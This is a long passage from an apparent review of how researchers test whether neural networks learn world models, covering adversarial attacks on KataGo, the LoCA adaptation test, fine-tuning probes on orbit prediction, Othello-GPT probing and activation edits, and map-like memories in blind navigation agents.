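The ranges cover the four designs. At both sizes, errors were more than ten times as common in random games, even though the networks' results in the human column were nearly identical. Accuracy fell further in longer games. One large recurrent network was correct on 98.71% of positions in the length-matched random games but only 61.19% in the full-length ones.

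A network that gets all 75 parts right in 99% of positions from games unlike any in its training must have learned most of how moves change the board. Its mistakes more likely come from learning rules that are slightly wrong in rare cases, or from small errors that build up over a long game, than from a failure to learn the rules.

Because the network is trained to output the board, the benchmark tests only whether a network *can* track the state, not whether one trained to play would do so or would use the result. By Li and colleagues' definition, the board here is learned but not emergent.

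### Beating a program that plans

Go programs contain a model that their programmers gave them, whereas in the earlier cases nobody knew beforehand whether the network had a model that could have prevented its mistakes. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, chooses its moves by searching possible continuations under the real rules of the game, so it has an exact transition function. It compares the consequences of its options before every move. A neural network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning in the positions that the search reaches.

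Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights. Training took about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move:

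| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (already well beyond the best humans) | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million (over an hour per move on good home hardware) | 72% |

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. A group of stones in Go survives as long as it has *liberties*, which are empty points next to it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

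The likely cause is a heuristic. In *Ars Technica article about go*, forum user luigi quotes an explanation from KataGo's developer, David Wu. To estimate whether a group is safe, the network may do something like walking along it in every direction and adding up the liberties until it runs out of stones. This works for a group with ends, but in a ring the walk would never stop, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate a doomed group as safe. Wu says this is an oversimplification, but estimates that such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of natural games, so training would do little to correct it.

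Wang and colleagues found some support inside the network. They compared its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed those same channels.

Search doesn't remove the problem, because it relies on the network's estimates wherever it stops. If the network evaluates a doomed ring as safe, KataGo's search will correct the mistake only if it reaches the capture. More search helps, as the table shows, but even 10 million visits were often not enough.

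People can use the trick too. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie, a champion who had lost to the program AlphaGo, said in August 2026 that deliberately clumsy play could beat the best programs given the same head start. This was a livestream remark rather than a test, but it fits the earlier results.

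### Three attempts at a defense

The weakness is easy to explain to a novice, so it should be easy to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three attempts to do so.

The simplest defense was to train KataGo on the positions the attack exploited. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions containing rings, and the original attacker stopped winning. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, it beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives the attacker a success rate of 27% at 65,536 visits. The developer then added examples of the newer attacks to the training data, and another retrained attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

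They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. It tricks KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but was less effective against deeper search.

Next, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, so that KataGo practiced against each new attacker. The final version easily beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so this defense did make KataGo harder to attack when it searched deeply.

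The third attempt tested whether the network's architecture was the cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring points, which might favor the faulty way of counting. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its errors.

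### What failing and passing can establish

KataGo, like MuZero's search without guidance, is a planner that fails on unfamiliar inputs. The answer to all four questions at the start of this reference is yes for KataGo, yet it loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. The failures of the taxi and chess networks therefore show that these networks are unreliable on those inputs, but not that they lack a world model.

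A planner with a good map of Manhattan should recover from a single wrong turn. The network trained on shortest routes almost never did, so it was very unlikely to be planning with an accurate map and a reliable estimate of its position. It could still have had a partial map, or an accurate one that it used only on familiar routes.

As with the two-step task, passing a test rules out only the heuristics that would have failed it. After its extra practice, KataGo beat the original attacker every time, which ruled out the exact weakness that attacker had exploited, but it lost again to a slightly different ring. The taxi network trained on random walks completed nearly every trip with detours at half the steps, so it can't have been following memorized routes. But it could have succeeded by keeping track of its position and taking any open street that led roughly toward the destination, without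 comparing routes.

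## Retraining on a small change to see what spreads

A detour test changes only a network's situation, but researchers can also change the network itself by teaching it one new fact and checking what else it then does differently. On the nine-cell grid, deleting one connection from the planner's map changed its move in three cells, while correcting one entry in the table changed only one move. Similarly, a network that works from a shared model should change its behavior wherever the new fact has consequences, while one with separate rules should change only the rules that the retraining touched.

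### Lowering one reward

The Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA, applies this idea to agents that learn from reward. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The LoCA Regret*. An episode can end at either of two places, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. T1 lies inside a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains everywhere. Reaching T1 pays 4 and reaching T2 pays 2.
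2. The experimenters cut T1's reward to 1 and train the agent only inside the zone. It can discover the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains everywhere again. At intervals, the experimenters pause training, start the agent roughly midway between the two places, and check whether it reaches T2.

In a 25×4 grid, each reward loses 3% of its value for every step the agent takes to reach it. At first, T1 is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. After T1's reward is cut, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T1. Changing this one number reverses the best direction almost everywhere, even though the transition function stays the same.

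The score, called the LoCA regret, is the sum of (1 − f) × Δ over the checks in phase 3, where f is the share of runs that reach T2 and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that reaches T2 in every run at every check scores 0.

| Agent in the grid | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| Planner that recomputes the value of every state | 0 |
| The same planner, learning its model at a tenth of the speed | 0 |
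| Planner that updates only the value of its current state | 1.7 |
| Model-free agent | 14.9 |
| Planner whose model predicts two steps ahead at once | 24.9 |
| Planner whose model predicts five steps ahead at once | 34.8 |

The last two agents did worse than the model-free agent even though they have models. An agent's position in five steps depends on its actions along the way. These models learned while the agent was heading for T1, so they predict that even a step toward T2 leads back toward T1. The successor representation should have the same problem, since it also records where the old policy led.

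Researchers ran the test on MuZero in a version of Mountain Car, where a weak cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's best score was 2.2, compared with 7.3 for a model-free agent and 0 for an ideal planner.

### Planners that don't adapt

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent passes if it performs nearly optimally from all over the environment in both phases, even though it trains only inside the zone in phase 2. They tested PlaNet, which plans with a learned model each time it acts, and DreamerV2, which uses a learned model to improve its policy in advance. Each controlled a simulated arm in a task with two targets. Both did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2.

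The fault was mainly in how the models learned. Both agents train their models on stored past experience. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) examined the rewards that DreamerV2 predicted after phase 2. With a large store, old and new experience were mixed, and the agent predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 instead of 1. Since the reward at T2 is 2, an agent that planned perfectly with that estimate would still go to T1. With a small store, the estimate for T1 was right, but the network had forgotten the reward at T2.

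The researchers fixed this by changing which experiences the agent discards. Each new experience now replaced the oldest one *from the same neighborhood*, and both DreamerV2 and PlaNet passed. The researchers hadn't changed how either agent planned, so the earlier failures were not evidence that these agents lacked a model or didn't use it.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got agents of the same kinds to adapt in another way. They split the model into several, one for each group of states with similar rewards, and after a surprising reward they retrained only the model it contradicted. This slightly complicates the idea behind the test, because the agents adapted more widely when they shared less of their models across states. But in LoCA the consequence of the new reward has to spread, and planning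 can spread it across several models. A change that spreads through a network's weights may damage its predictions for other states.

Larger changes are harder still. *Mars* (2024) trained DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, in the survival game Crafter and put it in worlds with altered rules. Its average reward fell from 11.5 to 5.3 when the terrain followed new rules, and to 1.2 when three kinds of rules changed together. Both a planner with an outdated model and a collection of habits would do badly here, so the drop doesn't distinguish between them.

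Passing LoCA is also weaker evidence of a world model than it looks. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call this kind of adaptation "impossible to achieve without an internal world model", but an agent could do much the same with two tables, one giving the way to T1 from every state and the other the way to T2, plus stored distances and one number for the reward at each place. It follows the table for whichever place is worth more after allowing for distance. When T1's reward falls, the agent changes one number and heads for T2 from almost every state. It compares two outcomes, so it's more than a simple habit, but it has no transition function and couldn't find a way around a new wall.

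### Teaching a network made-up facts

LoCA needs an agent that learns from reward. For networks that learn to predict sequences, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose an *inductive bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not others when the data allow many. The method fine-tunes a network, meaning that it trains the network further on a small dataset, and looks at how it extrapolates. (Unlike the probes defined earlier, this one doesn't read activations.)

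Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right, left, right" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a few labeled sequences. If the network extrapolates from position, learning that the first sequence has label 1 should lead it to give the second sequence label 1 too.

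They repeat this with 100 random datasets of 100 examples each, always starting from the original network. They then score how consistently sequences that end in the same state get the same label, and how often sequences that end in different states get different labels. Both scores range from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. As with compression and distinction in the taxi tests, neither score means much without the other.

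Before fine-tuning, the networks had learned to predict the next move, either on the line or in Othello. Their preferred moves were legal 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% in Othello. The table compares three of the five designs with untrained copies that received only the fine-tuning. An LSTM is an older recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer design that also carries information forward from step to step.

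| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Untrained LSTM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Untrained Mamba | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

Fine-tuning may build new rules instead of revealing old ones. The untrained copies help test for this, because everything they learn comes from fine-tuning. On the line, learning to predict moves raised the same-state score for all five designs, so the probe detects something that was there before fine-tuning. The Othello results are harder to interpret, because the untrained transformer, which can't contain a model of Othello, scored as well as the trained one on the first measure and better on the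 second.

The trained transformer did contain useful information about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both copies to report which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores also did better on such tasks, and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but without their signs. Recomputing the three correlations for accuracy from their published scores gives the same sizes but negative signs, largely because of one untrained network with an extreme score. In these data, a better score on the Othello probe went with worse performance on new tasks about the board.

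### Grouping states by their legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate from the true state, they may use a coarser version of it. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states that have the same legal next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, so training a network only to make legal moves does little to teach it to tell them apart.

Two results support this. When the researchers fine-tuned an Othello network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board but one with exactly the right set of legal moves. They also split the different-state score according to whether the two states allow the same moves. For the Othello transformer it was 0.46 when they did and 0.63 when they didn't, and all the networks showed a gap in the same direction, both in Othello and on the line. (A later section finds similar groups of intersections inside the taxi network.)

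The grouping is real, but it explains almost none of the low Othello scores. Two different Othello boards rarely allow exactly the same moves, and leaving out the pairs that do raises the transformer's score only from 0.624 to 0.625.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

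A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions at regular intervals. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it is.

In Newton's mechanics, a system's state (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines everything that happens next. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on quantities calculated from this state, it extrapolated poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

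They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. For comparison, the researchers gave the true state to a very simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar training examples. The same search then found Newton's law all five times, so the data were good enough for a learner that had the state.

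This is strong evidence that fine-tuning didn't lead the network to Newton's law. It is weaker evidence for the suggestion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A formula search run on inaccurate predictions will partly fit their errors, so it can easily produce five strange formulas from five samples.

The result also doesn't show that the network had no world model at all, since a network could predict orbits by calculating the ellipse. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on new networks, using ordinary linear probes scored by R², where 1 means that the probe recovers a quantity perfectly. Networks given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Networks given only the last two positions represented the force better (0.999)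 than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but don't help much in calculating an ellipse, so these networks had to calculate how gravity would bend the path.

The Keplerian networks were also more accurate over long stretches, so training a network to predict accurately does not particularly favor Newton's description.

Liu and colleagues partly blame the original failure on how that network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors. A linear probe of its codes for the bins recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too rough for calculating distances. This may have made Newton's law harder to learn, but it can't fully explain the failure, because a network that predicts positions so precisely must represent them well somewhere. Liu and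 colleagues didn't fine-tune their own networks on new tasks, so nobody knows whether the one that represents force would pass the fine-tuning test that the original failed.

### A model that retraining doesn't reach

The most serious objection is that a network may use a world model while retraining changes something else. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) demonstrates this. Park trained a small transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The network saw only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, but a map of the world was plainly visible in its activations.

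Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles also made it much better at the other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances it could answer only questions about distance. So the same network, with the same map, can pass or fail the test depending on which kind of question it is fine-tuned on.

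The activations suggest why. Park trained a probe on ordinary cities and used it to locate the invented ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair of fine-tuning tasks included distance as when it didn't. In those cases, the network had not represented the invented cities in the same way as ordinary ones. The invented cities were not inherently hard to place, because a network that had them in its training data from the start located them as well as any others.

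Two networks that compute exactly the same function can respond differently to the same retraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze a simple case. Their networks multiply each input by the product of two weights, one per layer, so a coefficient of 4 could be 4 × 1 or 1 × 4. Fine-tuning starts from the learned first weight and resets the second, so one network starts with a first weight of 4 and the other with 1. The researchers prove that the sizes of the initial weights in the two layers affect how much fine-tuning reuses earlier learning, and they found similar effects in image classifiers and transformers.

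The amount of fine-tuning also affects the scores. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer of Vafa and colleagues scored 0.86 for same states and 0.36 for different ones. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. The probe therefore measures both a network and the procedure used to retrain it. This is useful for anyone who plans to use that procedure, but much less useful for finding out how the network worked before retraining.

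In a simpler example with language models, Vafa and colleagues showed o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they had the knowledge but didn't apply it.

The quality of a world model may still affect later learning. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. The more accurately a probe could read the state of the cube from a network, the more the network gained from further training with rewards, especially on hard cubes. A good world model may make wide adaptation more likely. If so, when the effects of retraining spread, that is some evidence for such a model. Effects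 that stay local are weaker evidence against one, because the retraining may have left the world model unchanged.

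## Decoding and editing the state of the world inside a network

Retraining changes the network that researchers are trying to understand. Probes and activation edits leave the weights unchanged, since a probe only reads the activations and an edit alters them for a single run. The best-known experiments that combine the two methods used a network that plays Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's color. A move can flip discs in several directions at once, and the same disc may flip many times in a game, so it takes some work to tell from a list of moves who owns which square.

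In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves with a legal move, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one copy on 20 million random games and another on about 110,000 championship games. In new games, the copy trained on random games ranked an illegal move highest 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy. To check for memorization, the researchers also trained a network without any of the games that begin with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network still ranked an illegal move highest only 0.02% of the time.

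### Training a probe, and checking it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Othello-GPT's activations show who owns square E6. The model has eight layers, each with 512 activations for every move in the list.

1. The researcher runs the network on many partial games and saves the 512 activations that one layer produces at the latest move. An ordinary program works out the true state of E6 in each game, which is black, white or empty.
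2. The probe has 512 weights for each of the three answers. It multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the products, and the answer with the highest total is its reading.
3. Training adjusts these weights on 80% of the examples until the readings match the true states as well as they can.
4. The remaining 20% of the examples give the probe's error rate.

This is a linear probe. Li and colleagues also trained a two-layer probe, which can respond to combinations of activations. The table gives the lowest error rate they found in any layer, averaged over the board.

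| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe had an error rate of 20% on the trained network and 27% on a network with random weights, so it found little that training had added. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A probe can do better than that even on a random network, because the network mixes up the list of moves without destroying it. The probe can still learn, for instance, that a square is occupied once somebody has moved there.

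The two-layer probe did hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it could not compute the board state by itself from that network's scrambled encoding of the moves. On the network trained on random games, its error fell to 1.7%. Training must therefore have made the board state much easier to decode.

Researchers can also scramble the labels, for example by pairing each possible last move with an arbitrary color and training the probe to report that color. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent those pairings. If a probe learns them anyway, the mapping comes from the probe's own training, and its success with the true labels is weaker evidence about the network. A third precaution is to use a simple probe, which the formal definition of a world model also requires. The original Othello result was weak on this point because only the more complex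 probe could decode the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed that weakness by changing the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly higher than that of the two-layer probe with the old labels.

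The new labels suit the network's task because it has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both if "mine" and "yours" swap after every turn. The activations that mark a disc as "mine" therefore mean black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for black can't reverse its answer every turn, but a two-layer probe can. Li and colleagues had concluded that the board's representation was essentially nonlinear because they used the wrong labels. A probe trained on the wrong labels can thus miss even a very simple representation.

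Nanda and colleagues' own untrained control is less useful. Its probe was right at most 37% of the time, but a probe that ignored the activations and always answered "empty" should be right about half the time, so their probe probably wasn't trained well. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is a better comparison, and was right 61.8% of the time.

Whether a square is empty is also trivial to decode, because a linear function of the moves shows whether anyone has moved there. Under the formal definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025, this does not count as something the network has learned, so only the colors of the pieces matter as evidence.

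### Changing one square

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the decoded board. They chose a square, such as E6, and a new state for it. They adjusted the activations in small steps, each in the direction that moved the probe's output most toward the new board. They repeated this over five layers, because later layers could otherwise pick up unedited information from earlier ones.

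If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N highest-ranked moves should be exactly those. The score counts the illegal moves in the network's top N plus the legal moves missing from it. These two counts are always equal, because each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with much simpler edits. If x is a layer's activations and v is the direction that the probe associates with "mine" at E6, they replaced x with

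x + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push, and did the same at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors per test case. The baseline column compares the unedited network's moves with the edited board.

| Edit | Source | Baseline | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, reachable position | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One square, unreachable position | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
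| Recolor a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Positions after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |

An average of 0.12 means that the network's list was perfect in at least 94% of cases. The unreachable positions are especially informative because no legal game leads to them. A network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences of earlier moves would have no basis for identifying legal moves there, yet Othello-GPT identified them just as accurately.

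Edits can also show which squares matter for a given move. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the copy trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many others mattered too, as one would expect after training on games between people trying to win.

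So Othello-GPT represents the state of the board, and its moves depend on that representation, though perhaps not always. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the whole board first became readable with the layer where the legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often became readable first, and this happened more often as the board filled up. It remained true when only the squares that made the moves legal had to be readable, instead of the whole board. Late in a game, when most of the board is full, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may use a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Edits to the board representation still worked in these positions, as the last row of the table shows, so the network probably uses both methods.

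### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It can't update the board after every move, as a programmer's code would. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers for this as there are moves in the longest game, which is 60.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one piece of this computation. Squares A4, B4, C4 and D4 run down from the top edge of the board. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, neuron 421 in the second layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours".

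Suppose White plays A4 when B4 and C4 are black and D4 is white. The two black discs are trapped, so they flip to white. It is now Black's turn, and A4, B4 and C4 all belong to the opponent, as the rule predicts.

Now suppose D4 is empty. White's move captures nothing in this column, so it must have captured discs in another direction. B4 and C4 stay black, so they are "mine" for Black, but the neuron still pushes them toward "theirs".

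The note's analysis of 50 games shows how often this happens:

| What A4 left behind | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both "theirs" | 37 | Fires, correctly |
| B4 or C4 "mine" | 7 | Fires, wrongly |
| B4 or C4 empty | 6 | Stays off |

The neuron was therefore right about B4 and C4 in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired. In the other seven, the network corrected the error by the fifth layer. In one of them, the probe's reading of C4 was "theirs" in the second layer, uncertain in the third and correctly "mine" in the fourth.

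The note also explains how neuron 421 stays off when B4 is empty. One first-layer neuron detects the move at A4 and pushes neuron 421 to fire. Another pushes more strongly against firing unless B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. It gets this information from three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the list to another.

No single rule determines how the network represents a square. In the game where the analysis began, neuron 421 accounted for about 37% of the change in the reading of C4 between the first and second layers, and two similar neurons accounted for another 30% of the second layer's direct contribution. The rule also applies only to this column, so a move at A5 needs other neurons.

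The note was part of a 2024 project whose members suspected that the network computes the whole board with a "bag" of independent heuristics like this one. They also found 610 neurons, each of which responds almost perfectly to a set of disc patterns that make one particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, and the note leaves the general claim to be verified in later work. Tracing one rule through 50 games gives good evidence that such rules exist, but it doesn't show that the network relies only on them.

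Some of Nanda and colleagues' results suggest something more systematic. A linear probe could read which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of about 97 out of 100. When the researchers reversed this signal for one disc, the average number of errors, measured against the board where that disc had not flipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Flips are what a move changes, so the signal captures a small part of the dynamics as well as the state. But this doesn't refute the bag of heuristics, because many local rules could together produce the flip signal.

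Othello-GPT therefore can't be classified as purely world-model-based or purely heuristic. Its internal representation of the board is accurate, and it uses that representation to choose moves, but it computes at least part of the representation with rules that are individually unreliable. The representation should be most accurate where many rules overlap and least accurate in rare positions where few apply. An explicit program for updating the board would not lose accuracy in rare positions.

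### Other networks and other rules

The Othello-GPT result is unlikely to be a fluke of one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy without labeled examples, and say that the models learned very similar board features. Recovering the board without labels also partly addresses the worry that a probe learns the board from its labels. But decoding the board, even from many networks, can't establish that a network uses it.

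Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, asked what happens when one network has to learn two sets of rules. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped row flip. If a move traps three discs, the middle one keeps its color.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own color.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the code for each square scrambled.

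They trained networks on 40 million games, half from each of two variants. The networks scored between 0.983 and 0.996 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

The networks represented the board in related formats for ordinary Othello and its variants. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank almost as well as a probe trained on that variant. For Iago, the directions of the Othello and Iago probes had a similarity of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after a single rotation in each layer. In the scrambled control, shuffled probe directions reached 0.68 after rotation, so a similarity of 0.68 alone would not be evidence of shared structure.

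Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip often share opening moves, but those moves produce different boards in each game. Until a move reveals which game is being played, a good predictor has to allow for both. Chawla and colleagues found that the network does this with a small group of components in its fourth and fifth layers. The fourth-layer part of this group responds strongly at squares where the two boards differ and hardly at all elsewhere.

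To test this group, they looked at moves that are legal in only one of the two games. With no intervention, 48% of the probability on such moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the whole group toward ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. As a control, they applied the same kind of push to the next most relevant attention head in the fifth layer, and the share didn't change. This control shows that the effect depends on where the push is applied, and many editing experiments lack one.

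Disabling the group lowered the probability on legal moves only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves that are legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary test of legal play would barely have detected the loss of the component that distinguishes the two games.

The network also tracked the DelFlank board poorly on move sequences that are legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both games at the tenth move, and likely none after the twelfth. On longer sequences that are legal in both, a probe read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing an early layer toward DelFlank raised the latter to 77%. The DelFlank board was therefore partly recoverable, but the network didn't normally compute it well on these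 sequences, which almost never appeared in training.

This is impressive evidence about state but weaker evidence about dynamics. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the fifth layer toward NoMidFlip, the network's moves changed, but the accuracy of the decoded NoMidFlip board hardly changed. The push seems to select which of two boards the network uses, not to change the rule for updating a board.

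### Maps inside navigation agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents couldn't see or feel anything and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. Their recurrent networks had no built-in map and learned from a reward for approaching and reaching the goal.

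The blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never encountered, compared with 94.0% for a sighted agent from another study. The blind agents took longer routes, with an efficiency of 62.9% compared with the sighted agent's 83.0%. An efficiency of 100% means always taking the shortest path, and a failed trip counts as zero.

Success alone is poor evidence of a map, because an agent can get around many houses by following walls, and these agents spent most of their time near walls. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a simple program that heads for the goal, follows any wall it hits, and always turns in the better direction, left or right. The program reached every goal but was only 46% efficient. The agents were therefore doing more than this kind of wall-following.

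To find out what the agents remembered, the researchers copied one agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent that had learned to use such memories. The second agent started from the same place with the same goal. It was 85.0% efficient and took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited. It did equally well going from the goal to the start, so the memory wasn't just a sequence of turns to repeat.

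The memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points between the first agent's 62.9% efficiency and the second agent's 85.0%, which is still a large effect. A second agent given a blank memory was about 13 points less efficient than one given a real memory, and so was one given the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each drawing by the area it shared with the true plan, divided by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents' memories and 12.5% for an untrained network's. They acknowledge that the memory alone wasn't enough to produce the drawings, since some of the detail came from the decoder, which had learned what houses look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to complete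 a corridor.

Two further results show that what an agent learns depends heavily on what it needs. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest paths. It completed every trip in that house but none in a new one. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of sighted agents, and they guess that sight makes easier solutions available. If so, blind and sighted agents may reach their goals about equally often by quite different means.

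The transplant shows that a memory contains useful information about a house. The second agent had to learn to read the memory, so the experiment is closer to a probe than to an edit. It doesn't show that the first agent used the information in the same way.

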